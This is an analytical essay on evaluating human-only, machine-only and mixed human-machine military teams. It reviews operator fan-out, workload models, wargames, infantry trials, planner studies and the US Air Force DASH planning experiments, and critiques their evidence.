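A fair trial of human-only, machine-only and mixed teams requires guards, robots, people to play the attackers and many nights of testing, so planners usually start with a calculation. The simplest one estimates fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it ready for its next unattended stretch.

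fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other machines she can attend to while the first runs by itself, and adding 1 includes the first machine.

Suppose a patrol robot at the air base drives along the fence for 300 seconds before it needs help, perhaps because a parked truck blocks its path. The guard takes 40 seconds to look through its camera and send it on. The fan-out is 300 ÷ 40 + 1, or 8.5, so she can run eight robots. They would take up 320 seconds of her time in each 340-second cycle, and a ninth would raise the total to 360 seconds.

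This assumes that the robots ask for help one at a time. In practice two will sometimes stop together, and one of them will have to wait. A robot may also stand still for a while because the guard has not noticed that it stopped. A later version of the formula adds this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 35 seconds of waiting, the guard's fan-out drops to 300 ÷ 75 + 1, or 5. Waiting time grows with the number of robots, so a waiting time measured with three robots would be too low for a team of eight. Evaluators have to measure it at roughly the team size they mean to use.

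### Why a ratio from a quiet night fails in an attack

An intruder alarm shortens neglect time and lengthens interaction time. The guard cannot leave a robot alone for five minutes when it has found someone at the perimeter, and identifying that person takes longer than steering around a truck. If neglect time falls to 60 seconds and interaction time rises to 60 seconds, fan-out is 2 without any waiting. With the same 35 seconds of waiting, it is about 1.6, so in practice the guard can handle only one robot.

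Suppose the base has given the operator five robots, the number that suited a quiet night, and three raise an alarm together. Each of the three needs half her time, so together they need one and a half times the attention she has, while the other two still need help when they get stuck behind trucks. If all five raise the alarm at once and she spends a minute on each, the last one waits four minutes. An attacker can deliberately cause this by shaking the fence in several places. Such an overload would hardly change a monthly average, because a month may contain only a few minutes of attack.

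Staffing every night for two robots per guard would leave most guards with nothing to do, and bored guards react slowly. The base could instead keep five robots per guard and have colleagues near a second screen. It could also program each robot to stop when it finds someone and keep its camera on him without further orders, which lengthens the robot's neglect time when that matters most. The guard could also command robots in groups, as one person did with a swarm of 100 in a field trial, but a calculation per robot would then no longer describe her work.

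Published estimates of operator capacity vary widely. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews the research on one person controlling several uncrewed vehicles and describes the operator's work as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next steers it along its route, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. An operator who has to fly by hand therefore has little attention left for anything else. One person can manage more vehicles when automation handles more of the inner loops.

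In one review, estimates of how many drones or missiles one operator can control vary with the operator's tasks. One group estimated that an operator responsible for both navigation and the camera could manage two small drones if the automation was reliable. In an experiment, operators who made only mission-level decisions handled up to twelve Tomahawk cruise missiles. Another team put the limit at eight for munitions that search for their own targets, but assumed capabilities that no such munition yet had. The estimate for uncrewed combat aircraft attacking enemy air defences was five. In that research, operators performed well with any level of decision support when workload was low, but their performance fell when it was high.

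Cummings and colleagues saw no clear way to compare these numbers, because the studies differed in what they counted as control and in how much they automated. Software has improved a great deal since 2007, which should have lengthened neglect times. But an attack shortens the longer times too, so a ratio measured in calm conditions has not necessarily become safer to rely on.

### A simulated pilot with three drones

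Fan-out assumes that an operator attends to one machine at a time, whereas task-network modelling allows for people doing several things at once. The modeller breaks a job into small tasks and links them in the order they can occur. Each task gets a duration, a probability for each possible outcome and a workload value. A computer then simulates the mission many times, drawing durations and outcomes at random.

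In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) at the US Air Force Institute of Technology modelled the workload of a fighter pilot who commands three drones. They used the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT), software that scores each task for its visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor demands (movements such as working the controls). In their model, receiving a radio message scores 6.6 in total, planning an attack with one drone 10.8, and planning one with three drones 11.8. The scores of overlapping tasks are added, so a pilot who receives a message while planning for three drones has a load of 18.4. They treated any load above 60 as near or beyond saturation, where the system demands more than the pilot can do effectively. These loads are calculated from the task scores, whereas a NASA-TLX score comes from asking the person who does the work.

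The model's durations and probabilities came from simulated engagements flown by nine experienced former military pilots. Each pilot flew four engagements in a simulated cockpit, with their own fighter and three drones against four enemy aircraft. A bomber arrived after ten minutes, and any enemy still flying could then attack it, so the task was in effect a form of escort. Andrews and colleagues used video of the engagements to measure how long each action took and how often it succeeded. To validate the model, they compared its timings and mission results with those of the pilots.

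The study varied only whether the pilot had the drones, and analysed a thousand simulated engagements. The workload averages come from thirty of those engagements.

| Result | Fighter alone | Fighter with three drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft surviving, out of four | 3.78 | 1.58 |
| Engagements in which all four were destroyed | 0% | 18.4% |
| Average workload | 33.83 | 42.34 |
| Highest workload in a typical run | 47 | 61 |

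The pilot's average load rose by a quarter but stayed well below the threshold of 60. His load peaked at 61 during the attack, when he was scanning the sky, checking whether a target had gone down, navigating and listening to the radio at once. A second radio message later pushed it over the threshold again. Andrews and colleagues judged that the extra firepower was probably worth the extra load, provided someone took over part of the pilot's radio traffic. This is the study's most useful result because designers can act on it before anyone builds a cockpit. A guard with three robots may have the same problem when her sergeant phones for an update.

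The mission results are weaker evidence about teaming than the table suggests, because they compare four aircraft with one, and the researchers expected the larger force to do better. An air force with a fixed budget would need to compare three drones with whatever else the same money would buy, such as part of a second crewed fighter. The study also did not run the drones without the pilot, so it cannot show what he added.

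The figure for the lone fighter is also less well supported than the figure for the fighter with drones. Every pilot in the video had three drones, and the model assumes that each pilot sent them ahead before joining the fight. Andrews and colleagues created the crewed-only version by removing the drone tasks and keeping the rest. A pilot who knew he was alone would probably fight differently from one who was used to holding back, and might shoot down more than the model's figure of 0.22 enemy aircraft per engagement.

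The workload figures are more likely to be too low than too high, and with the peak already at 61, even a small increase matters. Going from one drone to three adds only one point to the planning task. The model also omits the physical strain of hard manoeuvres and some routine scanning of instruments and airspace, which the researchers acknowledge would probably have raised the load.

In *Human Performance Modeling*, the thesis behind the paper, Andrews (2020) compared five conditions that differed in how abstract the pilot's commands were. At the simplest level the pilot tells a drone to turn left, and at the highest to attack a target, with the drone handling the flying. In the published model, a high-level command adds slightly less to the pilot's workload than a low-level one (6.6 against 7.3). The thesis concludes that a mixture of command levels would let a pilot manage up to three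 drones at an acceptable workload. The scenario contained three drones, so this number is not a limit found with the model. The paper leaves for future work how many drones one pilot can manage.

### Poor radio links and a computer in the operator's seat

To find out how a team of people and drones copes when the communication link is slow or partly broken, evaluators need to test more combinations of faults than volunteers have time for. *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (Southern, 2010), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore replaced the volunteers with a computer model of an average operator.

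The simulated vehicles searched an area, tracked what they found and destroyed hostile targets. An automated planner shared out the work under human guidance, while the operator identified targets, confirmed weapon launches, asked for new plans and handled chat messages. Southern fitted log-normal curves to the response times of people who had done this job in an earlier experiment. These curves have many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones, and the model drew its own response times from them.

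He first ran the model under the conditions of the earlier experiment. The area covered, targets found and hostiles destroyed were statistically indistinguishable from the results with people. He then tested three network layouts, in which vehicles communicated with every other vehicle, within groups, or in a round-robin pattern. He also added message delays.

Good communications helped the team only slightly in searching the area and discovering targets, and performance on these tasks did not keep falling as communication failures increased. Tracking targets and destroying hostile ones got worse as delays grew, especially in more thinly connected networks. A likely reason is that a drone can keep searching its strip of ground with old instructions, but it needs fresh information to pursue a target. If the picture is ten seconds old, a man running at five metres a second is fifty metres from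 where the screen shows him.

A single figure for performance under jamming can mislead an assessment of durability. An evaluator at the air base who jammed the links and measured how much of the fence the drones still covered might conclude that the team was robust, even though it could be losing intruders after finding them. A specification for the radio link should therefore start from whichever function the base depends on is most sensitive to jamming, which here is tracking.

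Southern also tested whether the operator could make up for a poor network by having the planner produce new plans more often, and found no evidence that it helped. This counts against the common hope that the person in a mixed team will compensate when the technology performs poorly. But the simulated operator had only the options Southern gave it. A real guard with a frozen screen might telephone the tower, send a patrol on a hunch or tell every drone to stay where it was.

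The validation covers only the conditions in which people took part, and Southern used the model to go beyond them. People may slow down when the picture lags, or stop trusting it and issue the same order twice. A lesser problem is that a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so "statistically indistinguishable" is weaker than "the same". Southern lists further validation of the operator model among the work still to be done.

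### The human behaviour inside a model

All these methods reproduce the human behaviour that somebody built into them. If a modeller sets a guard's response time at ten seconds, the simulated guard will still respond in ten seconds to the fifth false alarm of the night and in the eleventh hour of the shift. The model therefore cannot show that real guards slow down in these conditions. Automation bias will also appear only if the modeller has specified how often the guard accepts a wrong label.

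Simulating a thousand engagements instead of ten shows more precisely what the model predicts, but provides no more evidence that pilots behave that way. In the AFIT model, the simulated behaviour is based on nine people. The model also gives all pilots the same skill and speed, so it cannot show how a weak pilot would cope with three drones. Andrews and colleagues themselves recommend combining such models with human trials, because people innovate and adapt in new situations in ways that are hard to predict.

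A model is more dependable for working out which aspects of human performance need measuring. Suppose a simulated mixed team stops more intruders than a human-only team whether the guard takes five seconds or fifty to judge a picture. The base can then measure judgment time later. If the ranking of the two teams reverses at twenty seconds, the base should measure judgment time first, with real guards, at night. Fan-out calculations can serve the same purpose. In the patrol robot example, with no waiting time, an interaction time of 20 seconds gives a fan-out of 16 and one of 60 seconds gives 6, so a planner who guesses the interaction time is largely guessing the fan-out too.

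### The Hudson Institute's wargames

In a wargame, real people command the opposing forces, and umpires or a computer model work out what happens when those forces meet. Players can do things that no modeller thought of. The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance how well the machines work, and in a game about the future many of those machines do not exist.

The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, ran a series of such games from 2024 to 2026 to help shape the US Navy's fleet. According to Janes' *Wargames underscore value of hedge or tailored forces touted by CNO*, the games were set in 2035–40. In the main scenario, China blockades Taiwan while Russia uses the opportunity to threaten the United States and its European allies. Another scenario involves fighting Iranian forces around the Red Sea. The players included serving American and allied military personnel, government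 officials and industry experts. Hudson released the full report, *Righting the Ship*, by Clark, Byrd and Patt, on 3 November 2026.

Its lead author, Bryan Clark, had concluded from the games in July that teaming concepts "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components of the team" (interview reported by Fabey, 2026, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force components*). He wants the Navy to work more on concepts that use only uncrewed systems. In his view, a decade of naval experiments had mostly treated drones as accessories to crewed ships, such as remote sensors, decoys or extra missile magazines.

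His main example is stealth. A submarine or an F-35 fighter survives by staying hidden, so a drone that accompanies it must be equally hard to detect or it will reveal them both. A stealthy drone with enough range is expensive and complicated, so the Navy can buy fewer of them and will be less willing to lose them. The drone then no longer has the low cost that made it attractive, and it may still reveal the submarine's position.

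In an earlier article, *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Clark (2025) proposed instead that the Navy keep a core fleet for most of its work and build separate "hedge forces" for the roughly 5 percent of problems that would overstretch that fleet. These forces would be made up mainly of uncrewed systems and based near the expected fight. Hudson's games and models suggested that an uncrewed missile vessel should carry between 16 and 32 weapons. A vessel with more is easier to detect and valuable enough for an enemy to fire several salvos at it. One with fewer often cannot get through a target's defences alone and has to coordinate with others, which is hard when communications are poor. Both the wargames and Southern's simulation treat dependence on the radio link as a weakness to design around.

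The purpose of the games limits the evidence they provide about teaming. Janes describes them as a way to develop hedge forces for the Navy's hardest scenarios, which is different from giving one group of players a mixed fleet and another an uncrewed fleet of equal cost, then comparing the results. According to its invitation, Hudson Institute's *Counter-C5ISR Tailored Forces Wargame* (2026), a half-day game about disrupting an enemy's command, communications and surveillance, similarly aimed to explore the composition and concepts of tailored forces, the Navy's term for this kind of specialised formation. Such games are good for generating ideas and exposing flaws in them, but they give little basis for a general verdict on an arrangement they were not designed to test.

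An "uncrewed-only" force still depends on people. Clark writes that people will have to maintain and command the hedge forces, and protect them when they are not in use. He suggests that small crewed warships could lead them. His concept therefore takes people off the vessels in a formation but may still leave them making its decisions. If a distant officer orders every shot, the flotilla is remotely operated rather than machine-only. In Clark's plan for Taiwan, drone boats and loitering munitions slow the invasion fleet, but defeating it requires missiles from crewed aircraft, submarines and surface ships. In *Hedging Bets*, an earlier Hudson study, Clark and Patt used a simulation to compare a hedge force with other approaches, and they also present it as a complement to existing forces.

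This is still a mixed team by the National Academies' test of interdependence, since the drones' work gives the crewed units more and better targets, but its members fight much farther apart than a pilot and a loyal wingman do. Clark's case is strongest against close teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed units travel together and each must work within the other's limits.

The objection that drones can compromise the stealth of the crewed forces they work with is weaker for protection missions, because an air base cannot hide and a convoy or a destroyer with its radar on has little stealth to lose. Clark accepts that a medium-sized uncrewed vessel could carry additional missiles for a carrier group, which might keep a group under attack from running out before it has stopped the last wave. The US Navy is still pursuing the idea, and in October 2026 one of its carrier strike groups became the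 first to sail with an uncrewed vessel. Prompted by that deployment, Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to the drones if the ship controlling them is lost. The same question applies to a hedge force commanded from a single corvette. The Navy's definition of tailored forces allows both approaches, because such a force may contain specialised packages, units of the main battle fleet, or both.

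### The case for teaming

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, recommends nearly the opposite. Its policy guide for Britain and the United States, *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, argues that interdependent teams of people and machines will be central to deterring a great-power war. The guide starts from the premise that the West will not have an obvious, lasting lead in AI and autonomy. Some opponents also have greater industrial capacity and are closer to the likely battlefields, so they may be able to field more of everything.

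If both sides can get similar machines, a lasting advantage has to come from something harder to copy. RUSI finds that advantage in how the two countries' armed forces work: they trust junior personnel to adapt and innovate, have experience in combining different kinds of forces, and suffer less from corruption, censorship and promotion for loyalty. A mixed team can use those strengths because people's judgment still shapes what the machines do. On this reasoning, a mostly uncrewed fleet is the riskier investment because China could answer it with a larger one.

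The guide argues about strategy and does not test any team. It assumes that better organisation will improve the performance of mixed teams, which an experiment would have to establish. For example, an officer's freedom to improvise is worth little if working with the machine leaves her only four seconds to decide. RUSI also concedes that armed forces must overcome several barriers before they can adopt such technology at scale.

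Clark and RUSI both want large numbers of cheaper systems that commanders can accept losing, and both expect people to remain in command. They disagree about where human judgment adds most. Clark would have people direct uncrewed formations from outside, while RUSI wants human judgment and machine capability developed together as one way of fighting. A wargame could test this if the same players fought the same scenario several times with close teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, with separate crewed and uncrewed formations, and with crewed forces alone, on equal budgets and against an opponent free to change its plan. The umpires would still have to assume a figure for how quickly an officer can understand what forty drones are doing, and that figure has to come from experiments with people.

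## Experiments comparing human-only, machine-only and mixed teams

The most direct way to compare teams is to give them the same task and change only who is on them. Ortiz, Barber and colleagues (2009) did this for the US Army in *Simulation to Assess an Unmanned System's Effect on Team Performance*, with 144 soldiers at two bases. The soldiers worked in fire teams, the four-person groups that make up an infantry squad, and defended a position in a marksmanship simulator. They faced 94 computer-generated attackers coming down sand dunes in one scenario and 74 running between the barrels and buildings of a quarry in the other. Each attacker stayed in view for a limited time, and a team's score was the number of attackers it destroyed.

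Every team played each scenario twice. The first time, the leader, two riflemen and a machine-gunner fought side by side. The second time, the gunner went to another room and used a camera and joystick to fire the gun, which stood on a motorised mount beside the riflemen. He could talk to his leader only by radio. Ortiz and colleagues expected the separation to hurt the team, and thought soldiers might be uneasy beside an unattended gun that moved and fired. They cite a 2007 case in which the Army sent three armed robots to Iraq and shelved them almost at once because soldiers saw the guns move without a command.

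Team scores did not differ significantly between the two arrangements at either base. Among the novices at the first base, who had served four months on average, the two arrangements scored almost the same (p = 0.93, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 93 times in 100). The more experienced soldiers at the second base faced harder targets, and their scores gave a p of 0.29. This is weaker evidence that the arrangements are equal, because the test statistic is compatible with a true difference of about half a standard deviation. The test also used 36 pairs of scores per base, although 72 soldiers make only 18 teams. It apparently counted each team once per scenario, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

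The order of the runs is a bigger problem. Every team ran the scenario first with the gunner in the line, so it already knew the scenario when it switched to the remote gun. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that practice could have hidden a real loss in performance. The soldiers also seemed to compensate for the missing gunner, so the riflemen may have been shooting more to make up for a slower machine gun, and a team total can hide that change.

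The gunner operated the gun remotely, and the team still needed four soldiers. At most, the trials suggest that a fire team can move its gunner out of the line of fire without losing much firepower. Ortiz and colleagues left computer control of the gun for later research.

### People guiding an automated planner

A study led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) went further and let software make most of the plan. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues gave one operator four simulated vehicles: two search drones, an armed drone and an uncrewed boat. As in Southern's computer model, the vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones.

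The vehicles divided tasks by auction. Each one calculated how much a task would improve its own plan and bid that amount, and the highest bidder took the task. Four vehicles could divide ten tasks this way in less than a second. When searching, however, a vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. It could therefore search nearby ground and neglect a distant corner of the map. A person looking at the whole map could notice the unsearched area and order a search there.

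The researchers compared people who could change the plan with a "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every plan the software proposed, usually in under half a second, and never added a search. Sessions lasted ten minutes, and the software offered a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

| Measure | People guiding the planner, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with new plans every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
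| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement (the planner managed 79–99% of the time) |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No difference |

People helped where the planner did not plan far ahead, but not with tracking, which depends on quickly calculating where several targets and vehicles will be next. They also did not help position the armed drone, because the software followed a simple rule that kept it close to any target the operator had marked as hostile.

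The 50 percent figure comes from only nine of the 31 participants, and an average operator would probably add less. These nine followed the instruction to review the planner's proposals when prompted. They changed about a third of the plans and performed significantly better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts some or all of the time. Cummings and colleagues then dropped the 22 from the comparison. They also cite earlier research in which operators who refused to work with the planner made the whole system perform worse and raised their own workload.

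The nine participants played more video games than average and had no military experience, while participants who had served tended to view uncrewed vehicles negatively. To get the 50 percent, an armed force would have to select or train people to cooperate with the planner, and this may be harder with its existing staff.

The replanning schedule also put the software at a disadvantage. The software covered more ground when it had longer between plans, probably because the vehicles searched when otherwise idle and frequent replanning reduced that idle time. The researchers had fixed the intervals for experimental control. At 120-second intervals, the software covered as much ground as the people did, although the people still found more targets. A newer planner that looks further ahead would leave its operator less to correct, so the size of the human contribution is specific to the software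 and schedule tested.

The obedient operator was also only a stand-in for a machine-only team, because that person still had to identify targets and approve missile launches. A person did both tasks in each arrangement, so the experiment measured what human judgment adds to the plan.

### Three people, three programs, or a mixture

Comparisons that include a true machine-only team are found only outside the military. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* reports an experiment with NeoCITIES, a simulation in which a team of three manages the response to civilian emergencies. The researchers tested teams made up of three people, two people and one AI program, one person and two programs, or three programs.

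In this task, the human-only teams had the lowest scores and the lowest team situation awareness, the AI-only teams had the highest, and the mixed teams were in between. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that awareness improved with the number of AI members.

The researchers also measured perceived team cognition, roughly the members' sense that they share an understanding of the work. It was highest in the human-only teams and 58 percent lower in the mixed teams, but it did not predict performance. An air base that chose between arrangements by asking its guards how well their team worked together could therefore easily choose the one that performs worst.

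A simulated emergency suits software in ways that guarding a real fence at night may not. The designers decide which events can occur and what counts as a good response, the program receives each event in a form it can process, and nobody tries to fool it. The result shows that a machine-only team can beat a mixed one on a well-defined task, but not how it would handle an unplanned situation, such as an electrician arriving with a flat battery in their tag.

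Some experiments produced the opposite ranking. The same survey describes a study of drone operations in which all-human teams were more efficient because they coordinated better. In another study, teams with a human-like software agent struggled to keep their coordination stable when conditions changed. In both, team members depended on getting information from one another at the right moment, and a program that never sends information unprompted can delay the whole crew.

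The loss can occur even when the supposed AI teammate is as capable as a person. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly played the AI member of the team. Human-only teams did better overall than the supposed human-AI teams, though the gap was not significant on easy tasks. Extra sessions did not significantly improve either kind of team. The experiment was small, with 22 teams, but weak software cannot explain its result, and people seem to have worked differently with a partner they believed was a machine.

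### When a mixed team beats its better member

These results fit a pattern already found across many fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which had tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever partner was better alone. Compared with the better partner alone, combinations gained when that partner was the person and lost when it was the AI. They also tended to lose on decision-making tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

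A second opinion often fails to help, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a guard at an air base correctly classifies 80 percent of the people at the fence as intruders or friends, a program gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong 2 percent of the time. They will disagree in the remaining 26 percent of cases, with the program right in 18 percent of all cases and the guard right in 8 percent.

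If the guard always follows her own judgment, the team scores 80 percent. If she settles disagreements by tossing a coin, it scores 85 percent, still below the program's 90 percent. To beat the program, she has to choose the right answer in more than 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69 percent. If the program improves to 98 percent while she stays at 80, the threshold rises to 92 percent. She would then have to be excellent at judging when the program is wrong, despite being much worse at the task itself.

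The guard can still clear that threshold if she has information the program lacks. For example, she sees in the work log that an electrician is due at the north gate, so she overrules the program there, but she defers to it in the dark. The nine cooperative operators in the MIT-led study had a similar advantage because they could see parts of the map beyond the planner's four waypoints. The guard gains no such advantage from seeing the same camera picture that the program has already analysed.

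The experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems that are several years old. If the pattern still holds, then as software improves, the machine will more often be the stronger partner, and a person's corrections will more often lower the score. But averages from short experiments may not carry over to a guard force. Many of the studies listed in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) pair one person with one AI system, and many of the teams existed only for the session. A guard who works with the same program for a year has time to learn where it fails.

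### The Air Force's planning sprints

The largest recent military comparisons concern headquarters work. In 2025 the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Each sprint covers one step of military planning. During each sprint, software companies write prototype tools, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, use them in a simulated war.

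In the first experiment, in April 2025, staff had to decide which actions towards something on the battlefield were possible, permitted and desirable, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Henley (2025), in the official release *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that human-machine teams took on average one-seventh as long to decide as unaided staff. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people did and made errors about as often.

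Using a different scenario the second time kept the staff from repeating their earlier answers. But they again did the unaided run first, so they had more practice and more contact with the developers by the time they used the tools. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold gain in speed, though it could more easily explain a small improvement in quality.

DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as crews working without it, with about the same accuracy.

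Officials' accounts of the gain in speed are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted this into a 400-fold difference in plans per minute, though the time to finish the set of plans differed by a factor of 120. The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines' recommendations were sixteen times faster. The officials may have timed different parts of the process or averaged over different tools. All the figures favour the software by a wide margin, but none should be used to calculate how many battle managers a headquarters needs.

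The number of options is even harder to interpret. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A battle manager with three minutes per problem would have 0.6 seconds to look at each option. She would read only the top few, so the software has to rank them well. The tools did rank their options, and some explained the ranking. Operators told DefenseScoop that the lists made them think of naval and space systems they would not have considered. A short list with one such suggestion may be more useful than the hundreds of other options.

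Some of the plans were wrong. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software that picks a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the sky is cloudy. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch than blatant ones. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, so a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid ones. Ohlund said a single change to the algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 percent.

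Machines and people made errors at similar rates, but the machines produced far more plans and therefore far more wrong ones. This changes the battle manager's job. Instead of writing three plans and knowing the reasoning behind each, she now has to find the flaw in a plan that software wrote eight seconds ago. Claude expected to keep a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to check the plans. The published error rates for the software do not measure how well people do that checking under time pressure.

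### Nineteen minutes against one

In the DASH 3 experiment in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had to draw up complete courses of action, covering the main attack or rescue and the refuelling, surveillance and other support it needs. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

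This compares the best machine with people in general. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, and picking the winner after the scores are in overstates how good it is. Suppose six tools were equally good, each producing valid plans 85 percent of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each. The best of the six would score about 94 percent on average, just by luck. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human crew, or the average tool against the average crew. The winner would also have to repeat its score on new problems.

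Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* also reports several of Ohlund's own reservations. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training that combined air, space, sea and cyber forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real networks and weapons data are secret, everybody worked with unclassified substitutes. The operators received about 20 pages of documents before the experiment and often forgot or misremembered the contents under pressure.

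The software had the same documents, so the data were new to both sides. But the company behind the 97 percent tool had put the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its algorithm could use. Part of the machine's score therefore reflects human preparation that the one-minute figure doesn't include. In a war, the company would have to repeat this work whenever the guidance changed. It might do so quickly, but the guidance might also change during an attack.

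Some of these conditions are realistic, since staff in wartime do face unfamiliar problems with incomplete training and too much to read. A tool that copes with all three is useful then. The low human score is therefore reasonable evidence that such crews might perform poorly in an unfamiliar crisis. But it is a poor estimate of how an experienced crew would handle a problem it trains for every week, where the gap between people and software would probably be much smaller.

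A less obvious weakness in the comparison is its handling of weather. The error Claude described after DASH 2 came from ignoring cloud. The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. The 97 percent figure therefore may not show that the software had learned to avoid the earlier mistake. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan without hallucinations can still send the wrong sensor into cloud.

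A viable plan may also need more work. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and Breaking Defense reports that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Protection was only part of the work. DASH 3 included two protective problems, rerouting aircraft after an attack on their home base and guarding a disabled navy ship as it drifted. The Air Force has not published separate scores for them. DASH 2 was mostly about attack, although the forces available included missile-defence batteries. Saving 18 minutes could matter a great deal to a commander who has to find an escort for the ship, but it matters less to a crew with a missile 40 seconds away, who have no time to plan and must rely on rules they prepared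 earlier.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three planning steps in one experiment, called MASH. Each simulation used government software to link three tools from different developers, with each tool's output becoming the next one's input. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier but could complete five or six in that time with the tool.

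Sochia's account is more relevant than another count of machine-generated options because it describes a mixed team's finished work. But it comes from one officer, and his team had an extra week of practice. Officials said that the plans increased in number and quality in the second week, while developers were changing the software in response to the operators' comments. The operators were presumably learning too. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions.

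Errors can accumulate when the steps are linked, which the single-step experiments could not show. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the whole chain is right only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A battle manager who checks the result after each step can stop an error before the next tool builds on it, but checking uses some of the time the software saved. To judge whether the checks are worthwhile, evaluators need to score the quality of completed tasks as well as count them.

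Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The U.S. Air Force release *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley) says the event's purpose was to build tools that recommend actions against targets and quickly generate courses of action. The laboratory's lead scientist for the event says in the release that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. The release gives no workload score to support this, and no figures for speed or accuracy. The organisers did record how each run went, with and without the companies' tools, so they have at least some of the data needed to support such a claim.

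Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where operators must weigh competing risks. Human judgment should matter more in these problems than in matching weapons to targets. Performance will also be harder to score, because experienced officers may disagree about which plan was best.

### The missing machine-only team

Military studies usually leave out the machine-only team. Neither the fire-team trials nor the Air Force simulation of a pilot with three drones included one. The MIT-led study came close by including an operator who obeyed the machine.

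| Study | Human-only | Mixed | Machine-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire teams | Yes | Yes, with a remotely operated gun | No |
| Guided planner | No | Yes | Approximated by an obedient operator |
| NeoCITIES | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DASH 1 | Yes | Yes | Solutions only |
| DASH 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes, but the main published scores are for the software | Plans only |

Unlike most military trials, the DASH experiments scored the software's plans separately, but nobody let the software choose a plan and carry it out. Although the organisers wanted to find out how well people work with the tools, the best-known figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3 compare unaided people with unaided software. The 97 percent is the score for the tool alone. An operator who edits its plans might raise that to 99 percent by catching mistakes, or lower it to 90 percent by changing sound plans.

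Armed forces that run these trials need to know how a machine-only team performs, even though there are good reasons not to give such a team live weapons and most of these forces intend to keep people in charge. Without that result, a commander cannot tell whether the person in a mixed team is helping the machine or slowing it down. The commander may have other reasons to keep that person, such as responsibility for the use of force, but should know how much protection is lost as a result.

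An experiment on planning would be fairly easy to run, since a bad plan in a simulation hurts nobody. The organisers could give the same set of problems to crews without software, to the software alone, and to crews who use it, with the order varied. Judges would score all the plans without knowing where each came from. The organisers could also slip in a few plans with a known flaw, such as an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, and count how many the crews approve.

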